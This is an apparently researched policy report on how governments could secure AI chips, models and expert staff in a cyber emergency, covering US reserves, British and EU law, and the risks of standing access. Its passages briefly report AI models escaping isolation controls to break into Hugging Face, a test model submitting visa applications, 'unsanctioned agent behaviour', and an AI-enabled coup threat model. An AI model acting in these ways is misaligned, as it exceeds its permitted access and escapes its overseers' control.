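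## Expert reserves and crisis plans

An expert reserve is a group of people outside government who have agreed to work for it in an emergency. A crisis plan sets out whom officials should call, what to ask for and who can approve the request. Chips and models are of little use without people who know how to run them, and most of those people work for AI companies.

### The skills a government would need

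Suppose the government has obtained the 6,400 chips and the model it needs for the weekend attack. It would need engineers to keep the cluster running, because chips and network links often fail. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 6,400 chips would have about nine interruptions in 72 hours:

419 ÷ 54 × 3 × (6,400 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 9

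Someone has to notice each failure and move the work to another server, possibly at four in the morning.

Other engineers would adapt the model to the job by connecting it to hospital logs, giving it the manuals for dialysis machines and pump controllers, and limiting what its agents can change without human approval. Retraining the model would need different specialists and probably more time than responders would have during the attack.

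Checking the model's findings for errors would take the most people. If the agents produce 20 findings for each of the 500 affected organisations, and each finding takes a person 15 minutes to check, the work would take 2,500 hours. To finish in three days, with each person working 12 hours a day, the government would need about 70 checkers. They would have to know both the equipment and the model, because the model may report a harmless pump setting as a break-in with no sign of doubt.

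A government that holds a copy of the weights also needs people to protect them by restricting who can read the file, watching for large transfers out of the data centre and checking the software that runs the model. Few people outside the developers have experience guarding anything similar.

### The executive reserve

The United States has several programmes for borrowing technical people from companies, none designed for an AI emergency.

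| Programme | Size | Members' legal status | Work | Call-up | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive reserve, Defense Department | Not public | Civilians who become temporary federal staff | Advising full-time officials | The Defense Secretary activates the unit | Financial disclosure; members may only advise |
| Detachment 201 | Seven officers | Part-time Army Reserve officers | Advising Army leaders | The Army can order reservists to active duty in a national emergency | General federal ethics law |
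| US Tech Force | About 1,000 planned | Full-time federal employees for about two years | Building and modernising agencies' software | None needed | General federal ethics law |

The oldest of these expert reserves is the National Defense Executive Reserve, authorized under the Defense Production Act. President Eisenhower established it in 1956, according to the Federal Register's *National Defense Executive Reserve Guidance* (1994). Business executives and other experts agree to fill senior government posts in a national defence emergency and train for them beforehand. *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that membership was low and few agencies took part.

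The reserve still exists, at least on paper. In June 2026 the Department of War's *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)* page invited senior civilians to express interest by email. The Pentagon does not appear to publish how many members the reserve has or whether any of them have AI expertise.

The Department of Defense's *National Defense Executive Reserve* (2021) sets the current rules for the Pentagon's part of the reserve. Some of these rules would suit an AI emergency well. Members must have the required security clearance before they join, so nobody would have to wait weeks for one during an attack. They are also supposed to train every year if there is money for it.

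Other rules would also hinder emergency access. Only the Defense Secretary can take on members when the department activates its unit, and they may then only advise the full-time officials who make policy. In training, members may not act or advise on anything pending before the department, so they could rehearse a hypothetical cyberattack but could not help with a real one from the week before. This restriction keeps company executives out of ordinary decisions, but it also prevents the routine use that makes emergency access fast.

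Members who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year count as special government employees, who are subject to looser ethics rules. They must disclose their finances before each appointment, but their outside employer may keep paying them. Most federal employees may not accept outside pay for their government work. This exception makes it much easier to recruit highly paid engineers, but they remain on the payroll of a company with an interest in the outcome.

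*Executive Order 12919*, issued in 1994, required 72 hours' notice before an agency could activate its unit, by which time the weekend attack would have been over. The 2012 order that replaced it dropped the waiting period, but the Secretary of Homeland Security must still determine in writing that an emergency exists.

Congress has considered two attempts to revive the reserve. Representatives Zach Nunn and Jim Himes introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect members' civilian jobs while they served. According to Congress Docket's summary, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes*, the government's personnel office would have 270 days to write rules on clearances, pay and recruitment, and departments would then have 180 days to form their units, so the reserve could take 15 months to rebuild. The bill would also have the government draw up a voluntary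 agreement with industry, using reserve members, on a subject such as recovery from a catastrophic cyberattack on critical infrastructure. By May 2026, the U.S. Congress' *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (2025) had not moved since its referral to committee a year earlier.

The other attempt is part of H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the Defense Production Act. It would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise". The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define this phrase. A wide definition would help, because the person who can fix a cluster at night is often not an executive.

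### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the U.S. Army commissioned four people from the technology industry into a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, and it added three more a year later. The Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists the first four as the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's former chief product officer, and a former OpenAI research leader. The newer members include Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack.

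The experts the Army commissions advise its leaders part-time and keep their civilian jobs. In the first year, they worked on munitions supply data, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. The Army has cut the time it takes to commission them from more than 18 months to about six. This is a good improvement, but it is still too slow for the Army to start recruiting people this way after a crisis begins.

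The government cannot use a rated order to conscript an engineer, but in a national emergency it can order engineers who have accepted reserve commissions to active duty without their consent for up to two years. Calling up Detachment 201 might do harm, however. During an attack on hospitals and utilities, Cloudflare would be busy defending its customers, and Knecht might be more useful there than at an Army base.

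Seven senior advisers could help a general decide what to ask for, but they could not do the work of 70 checkers, even if all seven had recent hands-on experience. Pentagon rules also bar members of the Ready Reserve, the part of the military reserve most liable to call-up, from joining the executive reserve, so the Pentagon probably could not count the same people in both reserves.

### The Tech Force and secondments

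The US Tech Force is larger than Detachment 201. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years. Partner companies can also lend experienced managers. In June 2026 the Pentagon began its own recruitment drive within the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Its purpose is to automate and improve government technology, according to *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026).

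These recruits already work for the government and have accounts on its systems, so an agency could move them to emergency work the same evening without a call-up. Most have never run a frontier model at a developer, but many could learn to check such a model's findings within weeks. In the weekend attack, CISA would need them first, but its parent department, Homeland Security, was not on an early list of participating departments published by The Washington Stand, a conservative news site. CISA could ask other departments to lend their recruits, preferably under an agreement made beforehand.

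The Pentagon also brings in private-sector executives to speed up the buying of weapons and equipment, through a programme called Business Operators for National Defense that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in February 2026. *Pentagon Recruits Business Operators for National Defense*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the programme as a direct channel for industry to shape policy and advises companies to check for conflicts of interest before sending anyone. This is good advice, because the programme involves staff from potential suppliers in the department's purchasing.

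### Plans for who calls whom

The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's tasks are to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, analyse the technology's development and effects, and identify the resources the department will need. That work could produce a crisis plan, but none of the tasks clearly requires one.

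Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made a much more specific proposal. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer run exercises on crises caused by highly advanced AI and then write plans for responding to them. The plans would have to describe in detail how the department would coordinate with AI developers, "compute cluster providers" and other officials in an acute crisis. The chief AI officer would also have to list gaps in the department's "authorities, relationships, personnel" that could prevent it from carrying out the plans.

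The list of gaps may be the most valuable part. Officials who write a plan tend to assume that the people they call will answer and have the authority to agree, and looking for gaps makes them check. The amendment sets no deadline for the plans, but the chief AI officer would have 180 days to give Congress milestones for each duty.

Harrigan would also require at least half of the technical staff preparing for advanced AI to have graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. An exchange programme would place officials at leading AI companies for at least 90 days at a time, giving the government people who know both the models and the engineers.

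Companies might be wary of a different clause, which requires the Pentagon to assess whether to build highly advanced AI in its own secure project. A developer asked to describe its data centres and key staff for a crisis plan could reasonably wonder whether the department would use the information to plan a rival project.

Harrigan submitted the amendment on 16 June for the House's fiscal 2027 defence bill, which is still not law. It is unclear whether the House voted on it. Even if Congress adopted it, the plans would cover only the Defense Department, so CISA would need its own.

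### The Super Intelligence Force

*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, September 2026) called for clear federal accountability for protecting critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that may settle who is responsible. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

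Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office behind the Tech Force; and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Together, these people could approve most of what responders would need. But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its members can act only through the powers of their own offices.

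The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, so the report is due in the first half of February 2027. At that meeting it also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

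The Force has also told AI companies to report incidents promptly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force first dealt with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

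A reporting system could also serve as a contact list, since each company would have to name someone to file reports and the government would need an official to receive them. The government could then use the same contacts to ask for help. However, companies may hesitate to call early if that official has threatened them with export controls, as Michael did that month.

The demand also has little legal basis. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments are voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, are not among them. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime, which would at least define what counts as an incident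 and set a deadline for reporting it.

### A first-day call list

Suppose CISA's duty officer learns at 8 p.m. on a Saturday that attackers are inside several hundred hospitals and utilities. The officer has an account with one developer and a list of the victims. The calls below use the arrangements that existed in early December 2026.

| Call | What the officer needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
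| 1. A large cloud provider | 6,400 chips for 72 hours | **Authority:** no reserved capacity, and no publicly named official to sign a rated order for it |
| 2. The developer CISA already uses | Fewer restrictions on finding software flaws; accounts for victims | **Contact:** someone on duty who can approve both |
| 3. Other developers | A search for accounts the attackers may be using | **Authority:** certainty that the companies may share what they find |
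| 4. Testers at the NSA and CAISI | People who know the newest models | **Authority:** permission to use those models in a real attack |
| 5. Gold Eagle, at the Treasury | The flaw identified and a patch distributed | **Contact:** equipment makers that have not joined |
| 6. The developer's engineers | Advice on errors and adaptation | **Clearance:** permission to see classified evidence about the attackers |
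| 7. The Defense Department | Experts from the executive reserve | **Authority:** activation by the Defense Secretary, for a unit that may have no AI experts |
| 8. The White House | A decision on whose customers lose service | **Authority:** an office with the legal power to decide for everyone |

The officer should call the cloud provider first. Even an emergency rated order can give the provider six hours to reply, so an order sent at 9 p.m. might not get an answer until 3 a.m. Installing the model and connecting it to victims' data can start only after that.

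The fourth call depends on the access terms under Executive Order 14409, which may allow only testing. The fifth is easier than it looks. The White House said when it launched Gold Eagle that software groups and infrastructure companies had helped to build it, so they already know the people there.

The legal problem in the third call arises partly because the 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber information expired on 30 January 2026. Congress was still considering its renewal in April, so a company's lawyers would first have to check whether the law was back in force.

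Only two of the eight gaps are missing contacts, which a list of night telephone numbers would mostly fix. A third is the delay over clearance, and officials could avoid some of it by preparing unclassified summaries for engineers. The other five gaps concern authority. A signed memo or a contract clause could close several of these, but someone has to write it before a crisis starts.

CISA could find these gaps cheaply with an unannounced weekend exercise, calling each number on the list and asking whoever answers what they are allowed to approve.

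### Industry experience and conflicts of interest

The case for borrowing company staff is strongest where the government has too few of its own. FEMA acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the Defense Production Act during the pandemic, which may have confused other agencies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends that governments build on industry's standards and bring in its expertise from the start, while "retaining authority over requirements". Microsoft would benefit from rules that resemble its existing practice, but it is right that governments should keep this authority.

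The objection is that officials with company ties will favour those companies, even if they aren't corrupt. An engineer from one developer knows its model best and will probably recommend it, and a tired official who knows little about AI will probably agree. A rule that company staff may only advise gives little protection in that situation.

Palantir's technology chief advises the Army as an officer, while Palantir sells the Army software under an agreement worth up to $10 billion. Federal law makes it a crime for officers to take part in government matters that affect their employer's finances, but general advice on what kind of technology to buy can help an employer without breaking that law. The science council writing the Force's risk study includes the heads of Nvidia, AMD and Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. They will advise on "model control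 and accountability", and their own companies may have to follow the resulting rules.

The Defense Production Act's section on unpaid experts also used to require agency heads to avoid, as far as possible, conflicts between those experts' public duties and private interests. Congress deleted that clause in 2009, according to the U.S. Code. The section still favours full-time, salaried staff and makes it a crime to use confidential information to speculate financially.

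The risk of favouritism depends on the job. An engineer who restarts failed servers has few chances to favour anyone. The risk is higher in decisions about which model to use, whose customers to cut off and whether a company caused the emergency. Full-time officials should make those decisions after hearing from at least two companies.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers were probably the best people to explain what the models had done, but their employer had the most to lose from the explanation. A rival's engineers could check their account, but they would have a conflict of interest too and would see OpenAI's secrets.

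The government needs experts on its own payroll for that work. Harrigan's exchange programme would help to produce them. Officials would return from a developer with recent experience and no company's interests to protect, though some might still hope to work there later.

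## Access arrangements in Britain and the European Union

Unlike the United States, Britain and the European Union (EU) usually cannot give legal orders to the companies whose AI they would need in a crisis, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Both can buy services, build their own computers and pass emergency laws, but a foreign government may still decide whether they get the models they need.

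### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's main link with the developers is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister who answered would not give a running commentary on which models the institute tests. The institute also studies models already in use, and in 2026 it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

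All of this depends on the developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

Like its American counterpart CAISI, the institute gets access only for testing. Its staff would still be very valuable in an emergency. Checking a model's findings in the weekend attack required about 70 people, and the institute has more than 70 employees who already know how these models fail. They would need partners who know the equipment.

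### The White House request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a model's pre-release tests. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The institute would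 not get to test the new models, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The administration then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing the Telegraph of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the two news reports. Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reversal, so the institute may have waited more than 17 days for the model that mattered most for cyber defence.

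The request delayed British testers but did not cut off British customers, who could use Opus 5.5 as soon as it went on sale. The June export controls were more serious because they led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone. But the September request shows that access can be delayed with little formality, since the White House asked and Anthropic apparently complied without any published order that Britain could have challenged.

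### What the memoranda promise

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with three developers. These set out what the parties hope to do together, but none guarantees service in an emergency.

| Developer | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | AI in public services, research and economic growth |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Adoption of AI, infrastructure and economic growth |
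| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Scientists' access to its research models, public services and safety research |

The memoranda are cautiously worded. The science and technology department, DSIT, signed the first two for the government. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) refers to a "shared intention", and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) to a "shared intent". A British official could not use either document to demand chips or a model in an emergency.

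The memoranda have led to some routine use, which may help more in a crisis than their wording. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and the first version is meant to help people find work and training. Building it requires security reviews, contracts and working contacts at the developer. The government could extend these to its cyber responders, even though the assistant itself would not help a hospital under attack.

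### Isambard-AI

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on publicly funded AI computers, much as NAIRR does in the United States. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips, four times as many as NAIRR's five machines of that class combined.

Isambard-AI is slightly too small for the whole weekend attack, which needs 6,400 chips. At 50 AI agents per eight-chip server and 80 agents per victim, as before, the machine could serve:

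5,448 ÷ 8 × 50 ÷ 80 ≈ 425 organisations

That is 85 per cent of the 500 victims, if every researcher stopped work. An attack in Britain might well have fewer victims than one in the United States, so the machine is large enough to be useful, but it would still need a model to run.

### What British emergency law could reach

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers than the Defense Production Act gives a US president, but for a much shorter time. In an emergency, the King can make temporary regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious harm. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property with or without compensation.

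An attack that cut off water, electricity or health services would meet the Act's definition of an emergency. Ministers would also have to show that the regulations were urgent and proportionate, and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

The Act's wording is broad enough to cover a data centre in Britain, including one owned by an American company, although it does not mention data centres or AI. Ministers could requisition the building and its servers, or order the operator to give hospitals priority, probably within a day. However, no government has much practice with these powers, since ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

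A model provider is harder to compel. If the model runs on servers in Virginia, British regulations cannot ensure that a user in Leeds has access to it. Ministers could order the developer's London office to provide access, but its staff may be unable to do so. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its parent company is American, and the chips and weights may be abroad.

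### Whether Britain should pass a new law

Proposals for new British powers have mostly concerned stopping or inspecting AI. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September 2026 members of the House of Lords called for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems. The government rejected the proposal, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

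*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The clause would let the government test foreign models but not otherwise use them, and it would be difficult to enforce abroad.

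The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on 6 December against a legal duty to have models tested before release. He told the BBC that Britain risked losing access to frontier models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

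Reynolds has a point, because developers are more candid with a partner than with a body that can punish them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. But Britain had no such law in September, and the institute still lost its access. Avoiding regulation can keep developers cooperative, but a decision in Washington can still end Britain's access.

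Britain could avoid part of this dispute by separating emergency service from safety regulation, because a developer that would resist a testing law might be willing to sell the government a contract for priority service.

### The EU's emergency act, step by step

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is an EU regulation of 2024 that has applied since 29 May 2026. The EU wrote it after the pandemic, when member states blocked exports of masks to each other and closed borders to workers. It works in stages:

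1. **Planning.** In ordinary times, the Commission (the EU's executive) and the member states prepare crisis procedures, train staff and run exercises.
2. **Vigilance mode.** If a threat could grow into an emergency within six months, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can activate this mode on a proposal from the Commission. Authorities then monitor supplies of critical goods and services, mainly with information that companies volunteer. The mode lasts up to six months and the Council can extend it.
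3. **Emergency mode.** If a crisis seriously disrupts the single market, the Council can activate emergency mode, also for up to six months at a time. The EU can then list the goods and services that are essential to the response.
4. **Priority-rated requests.** As a last resort in a severe shortage, the Commission can ask a company established in the EU to put certain orders ahead of its others.

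The last step sounds like a rated order in US law but is much weaker, because the company can decline. It might explain that it lacks the capacity or that the order would cost too much. The Commission originally proposed that companies must accept such an order or explain why they could not.

A company that accepts the order must put it ahead of its other contracts, and the Commission can fine it for a deliberate or grossly negligent failure to comply. In return, the company is protected from claims for breaking contracts governed by a member state's law. A cloud provider whose customer contracts are governed by English or Californian law would have less protection, which gives it another reason to decline.

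### Whether the act covers computing and AI

The act covers services as well as goods and does not exclude cloud computing or AI. If AI agents were indispensable to restoring hospitals, the EU could reasonably list access to them as a crisis-relevant service. Listing it would help authorities monitor supply and make it harder for one member state to keep the service for its own users.

Priority-rated requests fit computing less well. The Commission's 2022 proposal described them as orders to produce or supply goods, and a provider could argue that renting out time on a chip is a service. The Commission could not avoid this problem by requesting the chips themselves, because the act leaves semiconductors to a separate law, the European Chips Act. The priority orders under that law apply to chip factories and would not free any servers within days.

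Timing is a more basic problem. The Commission would have to propose emergency mode and the Council would have to agree before the Commission could send a request, and the company would then need time to reply. The act might help with a shortage that lasted months, but in a 72-hour attack, telephoning a willing cloud provider would almost certainly be faster.

The EU's AI Act gives officials compulsory access to models. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92, which let the AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in President Trump's executive order. But the AI Office can use the powers only to check a model's risks and its developer's compliance, not to obtain the model for emergency work such as repairing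 a water utility.

### EuroHPC and the cybersecurity reserve

EuroHPC is the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Its rules allow special access for emergencies and crisis management, which gives officials a legal basis for interrupting ordinary research. NAIRR's published guidance has no similar provision. EuroHPC's rules do not provide for installing a model on the machines or reserving a set number of chips for responding to a cyberattack.

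JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, is at Jülich in Germany and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The weekend attack would need 27 per cent of them. The EU paid half the machine's cost and has half its time, equivalent to about 12,000 chips on average, so it could in principle cover the job without using Germany's half.

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act created a cybersecurity reserve, through which the EU pays in advance for private security firms whose staff help member states during large incidents. The reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years. It comes closer to standing access than anything in the emergency act because the contracts exist before the attack. The EU could improve it cheaply by requiring the firms to maintain tested access to at least two strong models, including one they can run in Europe.

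### When Washington puts American users first

Suppose the weekend attack hits hospitals and utilities in Britain, the EU and the United States at the same time. British and European responders are using an American developer's hosted model. On Saturday night, the US government tells the developer to serve American users first.

The developer might slow or suspend its foreign accounts. A British contract promising priority would not help much, because a rated order takes precedence over it in the United States. Ministers could free up chips in a British data centre within a day, but they could not require the developer to send its model there. The EU would still be deciding whether to activate emergency mode. If it did issue a priority-rated request, the developer's European office would decline it.

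If the US government barred the developer from serving any foreigners, as it did in June, the hosted service would stop and asking for a place in the queue would be pointless. A dedicated copy already installed on a British government machine could keep running, and the developer could not switch it off if Britain had installed it on the same terms as the Pentagon's copies of Claude. But the developer might have to end its support, and Britain would have to decide whether to keep using American technology against the US government's wishes.

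### Machines, open models and guarantees

| Preparation | What it secures | What Washington could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing | Chips that officials can redirect | Future chip deliveries and support |
| Open-weight model stored locally | A working model that officials can alter | Very little, once they have downloaded it |
| Closed model installed locally | A stronger model on familiar terms | Updates, support and perhaps the legal right to use it |
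| Contract or treaty | Priority over other customers, or a promise not to cut off service | Service, if American law overrides the promise |

Several governments have responded to the June controls by trying to build more AI capacity at home. RUSI describes a European package that includes support for open-source AI and more computing infrastructure. It also describes a British coalition, which includes BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These plans may eventually reduce dependence, but they will take years, and officials would still want the best American models in a crisis if the domestic ones were well behind.

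Anyone can already download and run open-weight models. RUSI finds that some are closing in on the best closed models in cyber tests, although closed models are still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws. Responders could therefore use an open model to read logs and test repairs, and might need a closed model only when searching for a new flaw. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. A government might reasonably worry that one of these has hidden faults, so it should test the model well before an attack and limit what agents running on it can change.

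Company guarantees are useful but easy to overrate. After the US announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. That promise makes a government less likely to issue such an order casually, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the emergency. A better contract would require the developer to install the model on a machine in the customer's country and forbid the developer from disabling the model remotely.

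Governments could also build on an existing defence arrangement. The Pentagon has security-of-supply agreements with Britain and several EU members, under which each side can ask the other to prioritise its defence orders. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so the US government could issue a rated order to help British hospitals. However, it would have to choose to do so, and if both countries were attacked at once, it would probably help American hospitals first.

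Britain's most dependable preparation would be to keep a good open-weight model installed on Isambard-AI and to negotiate for a closed one beside it. Sixty-four chips, about 1 per cent of the machine, would be enough for responders to practise every week. Once a year, they could spend a weekend working without any American hosted services to find out which tasks they could no longer do.

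## Whether standing access builds trust or invites commandeering

Supporters of standing access think it gives officials and companies reasons to trust each other before a crisis. Critics think that with such access, officials learn what to take from the companies and get used to having it.

### The argument for standing access

The argument has three premises:

1. Crises move faster than governments can sign contracts.
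2. People make fewer mistakes with systems and colleagues they already know.
3. If both sides have agreed on terms beforehand, the government does not need to coerce anyone.

There is good evidence that emergency access needs to be arranged in advance. Attackers can gain control of a cloud system in under three hours, whereas FEMA's voluntary agreement on medical supplies took almost five months in 2020. Compulsion can also be slow. In 1952 the Truman administration told the Supreme Court that the Defense Production Act's procedure for seizing property was "much too cumbersome" for a strike that was hours away. The 2020 computing consortium started within days and without contracts, but only because its work was open and its machines were free.

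There is less evidence on the second premise, but what exists also supports it. The consortium helped experienced users far more than clinicians. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* finds that the health department ran into many problems using the Act during the pandemic, and that agencies with little contracting expertise often rely on the Defense Department, which uses the Act most. Familiarity can also cause mistakes, because staff who have used a model for a year without trouble may stop checking its work.

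The third premise is doubtful. Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon had originally agreed to the restrictions it later threatened to override. Agreed terms prevent coercion only if they cover what the government turns out to want and if the government would lose something by breaking them. The airline reserve meets both conditions. The military wants the flights that airlines have pledged, and if it ignored the airlines' right to refuse, it would risk losing volunteers it needs every week. An agreement on cyber defence could probably meet both conditions too, since few developers object to repairing hospitals' computer systems. An agreement that left surveillance or weapons unsettled would not meet both.

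### Whether routine access makes coercion cheaper

An official who wants to commandeer a model has to know who has it, where it runs and who can operate it. Standing access provides this information. If the model is already on government servers, the official may not need the company's help at all. Past sales also weaken a company's legal grounds for refusing a rated order. Dependence on the models may also make the government want more control over them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that if the armed forces come to rely on frontier models, the state will demand "assured access and override rights".

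Defenders of standing access can reply that the government does not need it to coerce companies. The export controls of June 2026, for example, did not depend on any contract. A government with three working suppliers also has less reason to force a fourth to cooperate.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, adds that a captured model is a "depreciating asset", so the government soon has to go back to the company it has just antagonised.

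That protects a company in a long dispute but not over a weekend, because a captured copy would be as useful for 72 hours as one the developer supplied willingly. A developer that fears this can offer priority access to a hosted service instead of an installed copy, but then the government depends on the developer's goodwill.

### When a company should leave

Companies that expect coercion may hold back. In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a developer to retrain its model. Staff don't strike, but they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The retraining takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. In reality too, the government cannot use a rated order to make an engineer stay.

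Staff may lose this power as AI takes over more of their work. jhallard thinks a developer run by 15 executives with automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers.

Refusing to cooperate also has risks, which a company has to weigh against those of taking part. According to Futurism, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March 2026 that AI companies would end up nationalised if they took white-collar jobs and spurned the military.

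Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains $200 million a year from government work. If the government overrode its terms, the company would lose $5 billion through departing staff and customers. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an override that taking part adds. Taking part is worthwhile as long as:

*p* × $5 billion < $200 million

*p* < 4%

If the arrangement adds 3 percentage points to the risk, the expected loss is $150 million and the company comes out $50 million ahead. If it adds 5 points, the expected loss is $250 million and the company should leave. A company that faces a 6 per cent risk inside the arrangement and 3 per cent outside it should stay, because only the added 3 points count.

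Better terms move the threshold:

| Terms | Yearly gain | Loss if overridden | Company should leave above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $200 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| An extra retainer of $100 million a year | $300 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| Compensation of $3 billion | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Binding limits that put weights and retraining off limits | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |

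Compensation only works if the company believes it will be paid. If the company thinks it has only an even chance of receiving the $3 billion, its expected loss is $3.5 billion and the threshold falls to 5.7 per cent. Binding limits may have the further benefit of making an override less likely. In this example they work better than compensation and cost the government less money, though the government gives up some freedom.

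This calculation is incomplete, and nobody can confidently tell a 3 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one. A loss of $5 billion could ruin a smaller developer, which should therefore leave earlier than the averages suggest. Leaving is also risky if the government punishes companies that refuse its terms, as it did after the February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic. The calculation also leaves out the hospitals, so a company could be right to leave on these figures even if its help in one bad weekend would have been worth far more to the public than $5 billion.

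### Privileged access and the risk of a coup

Commandeering threatens citizens as well as companies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes that discretion as one of the ways in which security forces keep a government tied to human values. Davidson and colleagues see three ways for AI to remove this check:

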